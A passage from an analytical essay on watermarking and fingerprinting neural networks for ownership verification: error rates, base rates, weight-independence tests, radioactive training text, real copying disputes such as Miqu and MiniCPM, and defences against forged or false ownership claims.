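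As printed, however, the derivation uses the probability that a single bit agrees, when it needs the probability that a whole image counts as a detection. This is conservative for independent models, because matching 27 bits is much less likely than matching one, but it is not conservative for copies. The published bound of 10⁻⁶ corresponds to a bit agreement of roughly 0.81. If bits agreed independently at that rate, only about 41% of images would count as detections, and a genuine copy would fall below both cut-offs.

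The bounds also treat the 1,000 images as independent, though all of them pass through the same model and decoder. If the decoder happens to mistake an unrelated model's output for a match, it may do so on many of the images.

The measured results are better than this calculation might suggest. Copies that the researchers had fine-tuned or pruned scored between 75% and 100%, with the lowest exactly at the upper cut-off. The only two independent models named in the results, CLIP and a variant of DINOv2, both scored zero. This is encouraging, but two models are far too few to confirm an error rate of one in 10,000.

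### Reporting both kinds of error

A true positive rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, ELLMark detected three of its four genuine marks but also accepted 88% of wrong keys. The standard practice is to fix the false positive rate first and then report the share of genuine copies that pass, as Zhao and colleagues did when they compared MarkTune with GaussMark at a false positive rate of 1%.

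The true positive rate needs a separate figure for each process a copy might go through, such as fine-tuning or distillation. In Poursiami and colleagues' experiments, a hyperdimensional classifier called AdaptHD passed at the 1% level in all 12 runs after fine-tuning, but in none of 12 after distillation. A combined rate of 50% would describe neither case. Calibrating the false positive rate did not help the mark survive distillation.

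A lower false positive rate requires a higher threshold, which some of LineageMark's marks fail after the model is modified. Very aggressive fine-tuning reduced its score to 25 of 32 bits in one test, and 4-bit quantization reduced some marks to 29. Both scores pass a threshold of 24. A false positive rate below 0.1% requires a threshold of 26, which the fine-tuned copy fails. A rate of one in a million requires 30, so the quantized marks that scored 29 fail as well.

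Often an evaluation finds no false positives at all, and it is tempting to report a rate of zero. If the true rate is f, the probability of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper bound at 95% confidence:

f ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

To show that a false-positive rate is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials with no false positives. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. The same formula applies to missed copies. To show that a scheme misses fewer than 5% of them, a tester needs to check 59 copies and miss none.

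The formula counts only independent trials, and *SHIELD*'s evaluation is unusually frank about what that means. After choosing the threshold from an earlier analysis of all 150 marked models, the researchers set aside 80 of them, covering 16 scenes. They then ran 20 new trials on each, reading the mark from the wrong set of blobs. None of the 1,600 trials gave a false positive. The upper bound depends on what one counts:

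| Unit treated as independent | Number | Upper bound on the false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | 1,600 | 0.19% |
| Model | 80 | 3.68% |
| Scene | 16 | 17.07% |

The 20 trials on one model share a hidden picture, and the five models of one scene share everything except the picture. If something about a scene made false positives likely, all its trials would tend to fail together, so the 1,600 trials would provide only 16 independent tests for that problem. The last two rows therefore give upper bounds on the share of models, and of scenes, that would produce any false positive in such a test. Even the largest bound may be too low, because the hidden picture strongly affects the score and the experiments used only five pictures. Counting pictures as the independent units would raise the bound to 45%.

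Choosing a threshold from the same data used to test it can also make a scheme look better than it is. *SHIELD* handles this well. On the 16 scenes, the highest innocent score was 0.498 and the lowest genuine score was 0.815, so any threshold between them would have given the same verdicts. *SHIELD* derived a threshold of 0.657 from the other 14 scenes alone, and it falls within that range.

### Testing many keys

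A false positive rate applies to one test, and verification often involves many. Someone who wants to know which of 100 registered developers contributed to an adapted model may try all 100 keys. If each wrong key passes with probability p, the probability that at least one of K wrong keys passes is at most K × p, even if the tests are correlated. Assuming fair coin flips, p is 0.35% at LineageMark's threshold, so the upper bound for 100 wrong keys is 35%. If the tests are also independent, the probability is about 30%.

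To keep the overall rate at 1%, the verifier divides it by the number of keys, so each of the 100 keys is allowed 0.01%. With 32 bits, this raises the threshold from 24 matches to 27. Only the formula can justify a rate that low here, because Zhang and colleagues' measurements are consistent with a rate of up to 2.78% per key, and multiplying that by 100 gives a limit above 100%.

The same correction applies to an owner who tests one key on many models, or tries several versions of a test and reports the best result. If the owner in Ding and colleagues' paper tested a suspect model with all five subspace sizes, they would have to multiply the best p-value by five. The correction requires knowing how many attempts were made, so a claimant who generates keys until one fits, and doesn't disclose the failures, can make a chance match look like proof. Even a properly corrected error rate is not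 the probability that an accused operator is innocent, which also depends on how common copying is.

A short payload may be too short for a large search. Checking 100 keys against 1,000 models takes 100,000 tests, so keeping the overall false-positive rate to 1% means allowing each test a rate of only one in ten million. With 32 bits, the verifier would have to require 31 matches, and LineageMark's mark would no longer pass after 4-bit quantization. With a random 128-bit payload, the verifier could keep the threshold at 75%, because fair coin flips produce 96 or more matches out of 128 only about six times in a billion.

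## What a high score is evidence of

A well-calibrated threshold limits how often an innocent model passes by chance, but an owner who complains to a court or a model-hosting website needs to show more than a score above the threshold. Owners use the same score to support three claims: that the suspect model contains the mark, that it derives from the marked model, and that its operator infringed their rights. The score can directly support the first claim, but the other two depend on other facts, and the score can be just as high when those facts are absent.

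### From presence to descent to infringement

The presence of a watermark means only that the suspect model agrees with the key more closely than would be expected under the null hypothesis. To conclude that the suspect descends from the marked model, the judge must also accept that the test reached the suspect itself, not another company's model behind the same service. The null hypothesis must cover independently trained models, including those trained on similar data. Finally, there must have been no way for the key's contents to reach the suspect except through the marked model.

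A leaked key undermines this inference. In a private verification, the owner shows the key to a third party, and Adi and colleagues assume this party is honest and keeps it secret. If the secret questions and answers leak, a developer who has never used the marked model may collect them when scraping the web and train on them.

An operator has infringed only if the claimant has rights in the marked model, the operator lacked permission, and the law or a contract forbids what the operator did. The claimant's rights are doubtful if the claimant built the model on someone else's weights or only added a mark to a model from a public website. Terms of service usually bind only those who agreed to them, so a company that bought a model's answers from a reseller may be in a different legal position from the reseller.

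### Five hard cases

| Suspect | Likely score | Derives from the marked model? | Infringement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed copy | High | Yes | No, if the operator keeps to the licence |
| Descendant of a version saved before marking | Chance level | No, but it derives from the owner's earlier version | Possibly |
| Merged model with 10% of the marked weights | Depends on the mark's length | In part | Depends on the licence |
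| Descendant that has lost the mark | Chance level | Yes | Possibly |
| Independent model trained on leaked triggers | High | No | Not on this evidence |

Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If an employee steals one saved before the owner embeds the mark, models derived from it will score like unrelated models. The key works properly and the owner's complaint may be justified, but the test can't detect a mark that the stolen version never had.

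A tiny p-value doesn't mean that the operator copied much. Suppose the verifier reads each bit as the sign of a weighted sum, as in Uchida and colleagues' scheme. In the marked model every sum is 2 on the correct side of zero, and in an unrelated model the sums vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the two are merged with a 10% share for the marked model, the sums average 0.2 on the correct side with a standard deviation of 0.9, so each bit is correct about 59% of the time. At that same 10% share, a 32-bit payload would usually give about 19 matches and would reach a threshold of 24 only 4% of the time, while a 1,000-bit payload would give about 588 matches. Independent coin flips would reach 588 less than once in 50 million tries.

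An owner can guard against leaked triggers by keeping some in reserve. Suppose a trigger set has 100 questions with ten possible answers each, and 30 of them became public in an earlier dispute. An independent model that learned those 30 would match them all, plus about seven of the other 70 by chance. Its score of 37 out of 100 would have a p-value below one in a trillion. But on the 70 unpublished questions it would score only seven, the average for an unrelated model. A judge should therefore ask which triggers have ever left the owner's possession, and count only the others.

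### When a changed model is still the owner's

Adi and colleagues left open how much someone must change a model before they can call it their own. A watermark score can't settle this, because it measures how well the mark survived, which varies for reasons unrelated to ownership. After being adapted to new tasks, their CIFAR-10 model still gave 72% of the prearranged answers and their ImageNet model 24%. A rule that treated a model as the original owner's while it gave at least half of these answers would cover only the first, but the difference in scores doesn't show that the owner has a stronger claim to it.

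Their definition of a persistent backdoor suggests another answer. A backdoor is persistent if anyone who can remove it while keeping the model accurate could have made an equally accurate model in the same time from any other starting point, so a thief who removes one has done enough work that the stolen weights no longer gave an advantage. This is a sensible limit on what a watermark can be expected to survive, but a less attractive rule of ownership, because it would favour a thief with a large enough computing budget.

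A model's origin can also remain detectable after extensive fine-tuning. Llemma, a mathematical language model, started from Meta's Llama 2 and trained on a further 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's own training, but its weights still show where it came from. No test of the weights can settle whether its developers may call it theirs, because that depends on Llama 2's license.

### Nine right accusations out of 19

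Even the step from a positive test to descent depends on how common copies are among the models tested. Suppose an owner scans 10,000 models, of which 10 are copies, using a test with a false positive rate of 0.1% and a true positive rate of 90%:

| | Copies | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Number scanned | 10 | 9,990 |
| Accused | 9 | about 10 |
| Cleared | 1 | about 9,980 |

About 9 of the 19 accusations are right, or 47%, even though the test wrongly accuses only one innocent model in 1,000. The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

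odds after a positive test = odds before × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

Here the odds of copying before the test are 10 to 9,990, and a positive result multiplies them by 900, to about 9 to 10. If other evidence had already made the odds even, the same result would raise them to 900 to 1. A mark is therefore much more convincing when it confirms a specific suspicion than when it turns up in a search.

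For 99% of the scan's accusations to be correct, the owner would need a false positive rate of about one in 110,000, without losing any true positives. Retesting the 19 accused models with a second, independent mark would also remove most of the false accusations.

This calculation covers only whether a model derives from the watermarked one. If four of the ten copies belong to licensed customers, the test should detect 5.4 of the six unlicensed copies on average, and only about 28% of the accusations would identify an infringer. Lowering the false positive rate would not separate licensed copies from unlicensed ones.

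### Tests of descent that need no mark

An owner can also look for evidence that one model descends from another by comparing their weights directly, which requires no embedded watermark. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test the null hypothesis that two models began training from independently drawn random weights.

The method relies on the order of the hidden units, which are the units inside a network's layers. The random starting weights determine this order, and fine-tuning normally doesn't change it. The unit in a suspect model that most resembles the owner's unit 17 should therefore also be unit 17 if the models are related, but could be any unit if they aren't.

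Zhu and colleagues pair the units of the two models by similarity and measure how closely the pairing follows the original numbering. With ten units in each model, there are 3,628,800 possible pairings, and only one matches every unit to the unit with the same number. Real layers have thousands of units, so the p-values for related models can be extremely small.

The p-values are exact, which means that the stated false positive rate is the true one and not an approximation. This requires three assumptions:

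- Shuffling the hidden units does not change the probability of any set of starting weights.
- Training treats every unit alike, so that shuffling the units before training has the same effect as shuffling them afterwards.
- The two models share an architecture.

Standard training methods satisfy the condition on training, but a method that set each unit's learning rate according to its number would not. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, requires a more general version of the proof. The assumptions about starting weights and training apply only to the owner's model, so an owner doesn't have to trust the suspect's developer to get a valid p-value. The training data can be anything, so two developers who happened to use the same text would still count as independent. Dataset inference could not guarantee this.

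The tests correctly identified all 69 related pairs, including those with Llemma, among the 210 pairs formed by 21 open-weight models with Llama 2's architecture.

A thief can defeat the exact test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, so Zhu and colleagues also built a version that first matches corresponding units. It tolerates shuffling, different architectures and retrained layers, but its p-values are no longer provably exact. On the 141 unrelated pairs, they were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values should be. This version can also trace individual parts of a model. It identified which layers Meta had taken from Llama 3.1-8B to initialize the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

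These tests handle several of the hard cases better than a watermark does. They can identify a descendant that has lost its mark or that came from an unmarked checkpoint, and leaked triggers do not affect their results. But they do not show which model came first. Two companies that separately fine-tune the same public model will produce related models, although neither copied the other. A secret mark embedded at a known date helps with this, because only descendants of the marked version should have it. The tests also need both models' weights. Zhu and colleagues explicitly count a distilled model as independent of its teacher.

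If a service returns only text, the owner can use a fingerprint. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) search for text that, when added to a multiple-choice question, makes the owner's model switch to an answer it had given a low probability. They then count how often the same text makes the suspect model switch to that answer. A fine-tuned or compressed copy should switch to it more often than an unrelated model.

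Across four families of models, a randomly chosen derived model outscored a randomly chosen independent one 98.6% of the time on average. The separation was perfect for three families, so the figure for the fourth must have been about 94%. The score therefore ranks models well, but these figures don't give its error rate at a fixed threshold. The mathematical guarantee assumes limits on how far derived models drift and how often independent ones make the same switch. The second limit matters in practice because Wu and colleagues found that very strong perturbations can make unrelated models switch too.

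### Radioactive text

Comparing weights can't reveal distillation, but a student model trained on text with a content watermark may inherit the watermark's bias. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) calls such text radioactive because it contaminates models trained on it.

The researchers used Llama-2-chat-7B, the teacher, to write about 100,000 instructions with answers, then fine-tuned Llama-1-7B, the student, on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked text. At each step, the watermark used the previous two tokens and a secret key to select a quarter of the vocabulary, and made those tokens more likely. To test the student, the researchers gave it new watermarked text from the teacher and recorded its most likely next token at each position. A student that was not trained on watermarked text should choose a favoured token 25% of the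 time.

A very small excess of favoured tokens is enough if the test scores many predictions. Sander and colleagues scored 225,000, for which the binomial formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.09 percentage points. A student that chose favoured tokens 25.4% of the time would have a p-value of about one in 100,000. They obtained p-values below that level with only 5% of the training text marked when they had access to the student's weights. They needed at least 10% when they had only the student's answers and didn't know which texts it had trained on.

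Repetition can produce false evidence. If the verifier's prompts contain marked text, a student may copy phrases from them, and the copied tokens will look like a learned preference. When Sander and colleagues tested models that had never trained on marked text, the average p-value was below 10⁻³⁰. After they excluded repeated sequences and those that appeared in the prompts, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for such models. A judge should therefore ask how the verifier removed duplicates before relying on a very low p-value.

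Sander and colleagues' null hypothesis is that the suspect did not train on the other model's outputs. Rejecting it does not show who collected those outputs or why. Sander and colleagues note that developers may train on a model's text unintentionally, for example when people hired to write training examples use ChatGPT. Detecting *radioactive* text is therefore evidence of training on the outputs, but does not establish deliberate distillation. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) uses the same test and describes a positive result as evidence of exposure to the watermark during training.

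Further training can also weaken or remove the traces. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that student models can learn to produce marked text, but lose the ability when they train further on ordinary text. In Sander and colleagues' 2024 experiments, a second round of fine-tuning on human-written text raised the p-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, so the evidence was weaker but still strong.

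### Successors in 2026

Researchers at Meta have since applied the idea to reasoning traces, the step-by-step working a model writes before its answer. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a student with 3 billion weights on mathematical reasoning from a teacher with 14 billion. They marked the teacher's text with three watermarks, and all three were clearly detectable in the student. The lowest p-value for their own watermark was 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. The test used the student's weights and the exact texts on which it had trained. An owner rarely has either, so this result is closer to an upper limit than to what an owner would find in a dispute. The test would also give the same result whether or not the teacher's owner had authorised the distillation, although *TextSeal* presents the method as a safeguard against "unauthorized distillation".

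Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, try to find the trace from the suspect's answers alone. Like GaussMark's verifier, they turn text into a gradient, but they calculate it with a small unmarked model of their own. They then proceed as follows:

1. They collect about 1,900 answers from the suspect and average their gradients.
2. They have the teacher answer other questions under the real key and 999 decoy keys, and average the gradients for each key.
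3. They remove the directions in which unmarked models commonly vary, because these mostly reflect the subject and style of the answers.
4. They rank the 1,000 keys by how closely their gradients line up with the suspect's. If the real key comes first, the p-value is 1/1,000.

They tested 1,200 students from 24 starting models at a false positive rate of 0.1%. When the watermark depended on only one previous token, their method detected 79% of the students, compared with 29% for the 2024 method. When it depended on three tokens, the rates were 45% and 1.3%. These are good results, but the base-rate problem remains. In the scan of 10,000 models, a method with a 79% detection rate would flag about eight of the ten students and ten innocent models.

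Chang and colleagues test the null hypothesis that the suspect's answers in a chosen subject contain no information about the real key. If the test rejects it, they conclude that the suspect trained on the teacher's marked text, which is a sound inference as long as the key is secret. The test doesn't show whether the operator questioned the teacher or got the text from somebody else.

The method's low sensitivity partly compensates for this. It performed no better than chance when 10% or less of the training text was marked, and detected more than 90% of students at a false positive rate of 1% when 75% was marked, so a few marked pages picked up from the web would probably not produce a positive result. The 2024 test with open weights can detect much smaller amounts, so a positive result from it is weaker evidence of systematic distillation.

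A negative result means little in either case. Chang and colleagues tested student models that had been trained on mathematics. At the 1% level, the test detected 83% of them with mathematical questions, 4% with programming questions and 1% with general conversation. Further training on other reasoning examples also reduced detection to 1%, although a test with access to the weights still detected 95% of the same students.

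A developer can also distill a teacher model using its scores instead of its text. The student writes several answers to each question, the stronger teacher scores them, and the developer trains the student to write answers that score well. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts a mark into these scores. The scoring model slightly raises the scores of good answers with a secretly chosen trait, such as solving a programming problem from the bottom up, and lowers those of good answers with the opposite trait. After training, the student shows the chosen traits more often.

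Li and colleagues detected all eight marked students in their calibrated tests and none of 40 unrelated models, though 40 clean results are compatible with a false positive rate of up to 7.2%. The harder problem is that some models prefer bottom-up solutions without being marked, so the verifier has to compare the suspect with a pool of innocent models, and the result depends on the quality of that pool. *Asking Back* (2026), which marks a teacher's behaviour instead of its wording, faces a similar problem because an assistant may already behave in ways that resemble the mark. It avoids this by testing only students with no previous training as assistants, but a real suspect will usually be an assistant.

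### What Anthropic's text watermark is meant to show

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text, mainly to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the method as a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. When several words would do equally well, a secret key and the preceding words determine the choice. Someone with the key can then estimate how likely Claude is to have helped write a passage.

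According to Anthropic's announcement, the mark shows only that Claude was likely involved at some point, and "doesn’t say anything about ownership or authorship". It also carries no information about the user. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that text written by a person can carry the mark after Claude has translated or proofread it. Neither document presents the watermark as a way to detect copied models.

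Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*, describes a complaint by the chief executive of the AI company Writer that the watermark effectively treats everything Claude writes as Anthropic's property. Bergmann rejects this, pointing out that neither American nor European law recognises an AI as an author. Researchers disagree about what text watermarks are for. *Robust LLM Watermarking with Minimal Semantic Distortion for IP Protection* (Dang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) presents its watermark as a way to "verify ownership" when someone copies a model through its answers. Wu and colleagues regard the origin of a text and the ownership of a model as separate problems. They are right that the score measures a text's origin, but that origin can still be evidence in an ownership dispute if the owner supplies the missing premises.

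Anthropic's watermark might provide such evidence in future. Chang and colleagues tested SynthID with a window of three tokens and detected 78% of 50 students at a false positive rate of 0.1%. But Claude's watermark cannot help with the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Chinese developers between May and July 2026, which took place before the marking began. A student trained on those exchanges has no mark to inherit, like a descendant of an unmarked checkpoint. Anthropic also warns that, for several older Claude models, the mark may be unreliable when a customer changes settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words.

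### Miqu and MiniCPM

In January 2024 an unknown user posted a language model called Miqu on the forum 4chan. It performed so well that people suspected it came from Mistral, a French AI company. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model we trained", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*.

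This is a rare case in which an owner publicly mentioned a watermark in a leaked language model. But Mensch's admission settled the matter for the public, since outsiders had no key to check the mark. The admission also complicated the question of ownership. Mistral had trained the model from Meta's Llama 2, as The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports, and Zhu and colleagues later confirmed this by examining the weights. If Meta had put a durable mark into Llama 2, Miqu could have passed both companies' tests. Both scores would have been correct evidence of descent, but neither would have shown what rights Mistral had against the customer or Meta had against Mistral.

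The dispute over MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 in June 2024 involved no watermark, but its evidence was better documented. Besides the evidence from the ancient characters, ECNS (2024) reports that the Stanford students' model had nearly the same structure and code as MiniCPM's, with some variables renamed. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) adds that the students' model used the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), including special symbols that MiniCPM's developers had invented.

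Some of these similarities are stronger evidence than others. MiniCPM's code was public, so anyone could have reused it and trained new weights. The ability to read the unpublished characters was stronger evidence, and the two models' shared mistakes in reading them were stronger still. Independent models that read a character correctly will agree, but they have little reason to make the same mistake. Liu Zhiyuan, a member of the Chinese team, told the news agency Xinhua that "even the error examples are the same", according to SHINE's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*.

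Both models were built on Meta's Llama 3, so their language components would have been related even if the students had done all their own work. A useful comparison of the weights would therefore have had to focus on the parts that MiniCPM's developers had added.

The South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model* reports that two of the students admitted "our architecture is very similar". MiniCPM, the model they were accused of copying, was an open model that anyone was free to build on. The complaint was that the students had presented it as their own work, and even a perfect match score could not have shown that they did.

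## Convincing a third party and resisting false claims

An owner who draws a key at random can calculate how rarely an unrelated model will match it, but a judge can't assume that a claimant's key was drawn at random. If the claimant chose the evidence because it would match, the calculated error rate doesn't apply, and an innocent developer may face what looks like overwhelming proof.

### Claims against models that nobody copied

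In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) acted as a dishonest claimant and attacked six schemes that test a suspect model by its outputs. Four are watermarks. Adi and colleagues use abstract images as triggers, and EWE ties its triggers to ordinary training data to make them harder to remove. A "blind" scheme uses triggers that look like ordinary images. DAWN alters a small share of a service's answers to customers, so that a model trained on those answers learns the alterations. The other two are fingerprints: dataset inference, and a scheme based on images altered to mislead the owner's model and its copies.

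The claimant had to deposit a dated record of the evidence before the suspect model existed, so the claimant could not inspect or query that model. The claimant had training data of the same kind as the suspect model's.

Liu and colleagues tried several ways for a judge to set the threshold. A strict judge uses the lowest score among known copies of the claimant's model. A judge they consider more realistic averages the scores of known copies and independent models, which usually gives a lower threshold. The table shows the results, in percent, for tests in which the two models differed in both design and training data.

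| Scheme | CIFAR-10: average / strict threshold | CIFAR-10: false claim's score | Amazon: average / strict threshold | Amazon: false claim's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images | 29.0 / 48.0 | 94.3 | 42.4 / 59.0 | 68.4 |
| EWE | 32.9 / 64.0 | 69.3 | 2.9 / 2.0 | 68.0 |
| Blind watermark | 61.5 / 100 | 94.3 | 55.5 / 56.0 | 68.4 |
| DAWN | 38.5 / 76.0 | 69.3 | 26.0 / 45.0 | 68.0 |
| Altered-image fingerprint | 57.5 / 87.0 | 94.3 | 28.5 / 36.0 | 68.4 |

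If a claimant labels each of 100 triggers at random from ten classes, the probability that an unrelated model matches at least 94 of the labels is below 10⁻⁸⁵. The innocent CIFAR-10 classifier matched 94 because the claimant had not chosen the labels at random.

The false claims beat the average threshold for all six schemes on every set of images, including ten categories from ImageNet. Liu and colleagues write that only the blind scheme withstood the claims under the strict threshold. Their figures differ slightly, since DAWN also withstood them in one CIFAR-10 test and the blind scheme failed on Amazon's model. The blind scheme's strict threshold on CIFAR-10 is also hardly usable, because it is 100%, and a genuine copy that no longer gave one of the expected answers would fail the test.

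Amazon's model powers Rekognition, a commercial service that analyses faces. Liu and colleagues did not know its design or training data. They prepared their evidence with CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and the service gave the planned answer for about 68 pictures out of 100. Each picture had two possible answers, so a random key would match 50 on average, and 68 or more about once in 5,000 tries. Dataset inference with honest evidence found no sign that Amazon had trained on CelebA, with an effect of 0 on a scale of 100, but with the false evidence the effect was 99.9.

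Preparing the evidence for the attack took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor once the claimant's models were ready. On CIFAR-10, a claimant with a 75% accurate model could still beat the average thresholds against a suspect model that was 86.3% accurate. But all of these tests used image classifiers and assumed that the claimant could get data like the suspect's. Liu and colleagues did not test models trained on rare or private data, which may be harder to claim falsely.

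### Mistakes that models share

Networks trained for the same task on similar data learn similar features and make some of the same mistakes. A slight change to a picture can often make a classifier mislabel it, and the changed picture, called an adversarial example, often misleads other classifiers too. If a claimant fills a trigger set with adversarial examples, the claimant's model gives the prearranged answers, but so do many models trained independently of it.

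The judge's usual checks all succeed: the claimant's model and the suspect both give the answers, the answers are wrong by ordinary standards, and the record is genuine and older than the suspect. Even together, these findings do not show that anyone copied anything.

Suppose the developer with ten secret questions had chosen ten mistakes that most models make, and an unrelated model makes each with probability 0.8. That model would pass a threshold of seven out of ten 87.9% of the time, as often as the damaged copy in the earlier example. With a randomly drawn key, the false positive rate at that threshold was about one in 110,000.

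Adi and colleagues require non-trivial ownership, which is meant to exclude claims prepared in advance, and they prove that their scheme satisfies this requirement. However, the proof assumes that a model labels meaningless images at random and is as accurate on a claimant's chosen pictures as on pictures in general. A claimant who looks for mistakes that different models share violates the second assumption.

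The shared mistakes in the MiniCPM dispute were better evidence because the developers had not selected them for being common. A judge who sees a list of matching errors should ask how the claimant compiled it.

### Sealed records and dates

The sealed record in Adi and colleagues' scheme is a cryptographic commitment. The owner makes one by combining a trigger with a random string, passing both through a one-way function and publishing the short result. The owner opens it by revealing the trigger and the string, so that anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the output with the published result. A commitment is binding if the owner cannot find a different trigger that gives the same result, and hiding if the result reveals no useful information about the trigger. Adi and colleagues commit to every trigger and every label separately, so the owner can later open some and keep the rest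 secret. They suggest publishing the commitments on a timestamped public board, such as a blockchain.

The date matters because anyone can easily invent a key for a finished model. In *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, Fan, Ng and Chan (2019) forged keys for two schemes without changing the marked models or using their training data. Forging a 256-bit mark for Uchida and colleagues' scheme took 50 seconds, or 2.5% of the model's training time. Forging a trigger set for Adi and colleagues' scheme took 100 seconds, or 5%. Both forgeries matched perfectly.

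Robustness did not distinguish the real marks from the forgeries either. After Fan and colleagues fine-tuned the second model for CIFAR-100, it gave 25.0% of the genuine prearranged answers and 27.8% of the forged ones. A dated commitment settles such a case because the forger needs the finished model and so can publish a record only after the owner has.

The same record does not stop the false claims described above. An early date shows that the claimant did not fit the evidence to this particular suspect model, but it does not show that the evidence would fail on other models of the same kind, including models trained after the claimant sealed it.

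Liu and colleagues recommend that the commitment cover the claimant's identity and model as well as the triggers. In 2023 they knew of no model with a timestamped record. Without such a record, a claimant can fit evidence directly to the suspect model, which is easier than finding evidence that works on unseen models.

### Payloads computed from the key

A scheme can also limit what the claimant is free to choose. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* describes NeuralMark, a white-box scheme based on Uchida and colleagues' method. The owner draws a random matrix K as the key and hashes it to get the payload, b = H(K). The slightest change to a hash function's input changes the whole output unpredictably.

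The owner also uses the payload to choose which weights will carry it. The owner lists a layer's weights, repeats the payload's bits alongside them and keeps only the weights paired with a 1. After four rounds, about one weight in 16 remains. Someone with a different key will mostly select different weights, which makes the owner's mark harder to overwrite.

A forger normally starts with a payload and adjusts the key until the model yields it. With NeuralMark, every adjustment replaces the payload, so there is nothing to approach gradually. Forged keys matched 100% of the bits under Uchida and colleagues' scheme but only 49% under NeuralMark. The second figure comes from ten random guesses and confirms little beyond what chance predicts. The calculation is more persuasive: a guess would match 226 of the 256 bits, the published threshold, about once in 2¹²⁶ attempts. (The paper gives a probability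 below 2⁻¹²⁸, which would require 227 matches.)

A thief can still generate a key honestly and use it to add a second, valid mark to a stolen model. According to the paper, the owner can respond by producing a version of the model with only the owner's mark, while the thief cannot produce one with only the thief's. In one test, all the bits of the owner's mark survived when the thief embedded a new mark at 1,000 times the original strength.

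A hash helps only if it covers everything the claimant can adjust. DAWN also computes its wrong answers with a secret key, but it deliberately ignores small changes to an input so that customers can't use them to avoid the watermark. This tolerance let Liu and colleagues adjust the inputs to fit the answers, and their false claim scored 69.3% even in the hardest CIFAR-10 test.

### Models that need a passport

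Fan and colleagues make the model's performance depend on the owner's evidence. After some of the network's layers, they add a passport layer, which multiplies each output channel by a scale factor γ and adds a shift β. It computes both from the preceding layer's weights W and two secret arrays, P_γ and P_β, which together form the passport:

γ = average of (W ∗ P_γ), β = average of (W ∗ P_β)

Here ∗ is the operation that the layer normally applies to its input. The signs of the scale factors can also encode the owner's name. A wrong passport gives the wrong scale factors and shifts, and the model performs badly, so a claimant has to present a passport that makes the model work.

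On CIFAR-10, the AlexNet network reached 90.9% accuracy with the genuine passport, compared with 91.1% without passport layers. With random passports it reached about 10%, which is no better than guessing. Forgers who had the training data reached up to 84% on AlexNet and 70% on a larger network, ResNet-18. After seeing these results, Fan and colleagues set the maximum acceptable loss at three percentage points for AlexNet and 20 for ResNet-18. The best AlexNet forgery fails that test but would pass if the judge allowed a loss of ten points.

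The owner can distribute the passport with the model, which makes the model about 10% slower to run and requires every customer to guard the passport. The owner can instead keep the passport private and train the model to work both with and without it. This more than doubled the training time, and the judge then needs the suspect's weights to insert the passport layers.

Liu and colleagues report that Yiming Chen and colleagues broke this defence in 2023 by showing that a forger can substitute a new passport and keep the model accurate, because a network can perform well with quite different scale factors. The forger in that attack did not have to get around a dated commitment, so an owner who uses passports should also publish one.

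### Fingerprints with a target

Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *FIT-Print* that fingerprinting tests are open to false ownership claims because of how they compare models. Many tests check whether two models respond alike to a list of inputs, without specifying what the response should be. A claimant can therefore choose unusually easy pictures, which every competent model classifies correctly and with high confidence. In a test of the ModelDiff method on dog breeds, such pictures reduced the average distance between the claimant's model and independent models from 0.131 to 0.093, below the 0.108 average for models that were derived from the claimant's.

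In FIT-Print, the owner registers a 256-bit target, such as a small black-and-white logo, and adjusts the test images until the model's responses reproduce it. The model does not change. A suspect model counts as a copy if its responses reproduce the target with at most 31.6% of the bits wrong. The probability that random test images meet this threshold is at most one in a billion.

That bound doesn't cover a claimant who searches for images that produce the target on many models. Shao and colleagues tested this attack separately, and the error rates on independent models barely changed. This is encouraging, but the experiment tried only one kind of attack, and a better one may exist.

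Liu and colleagues' results only partly support the argument that targeted evidence transfers poorly. On CIFAR-10, evidence that had to produce a specified wrong answer scored 69.3%, compared with 94.3% when any wrong answer would do. On ImageNet, the targeted evidence scored higher, at 87.6% compared with 72.6%. However, FIT-Print's target is more demanding than a single wrong label because it fixes 256 responses in advance.

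Shao and colleagues also report a 100% detection rate for copies and no false alarms on 144 independent models. The 144 are comparisons rather than separate models. The researchers made 12 derived models from each of four originals, then compared each original with the 36 derived from the other three. If the comparisons were independent, finding no false alarms would suggest a false positive rate of at most about 2%, but the evidence is much weaker because all the comparisons draw on the same four originals.

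### Trying the evidence on other models

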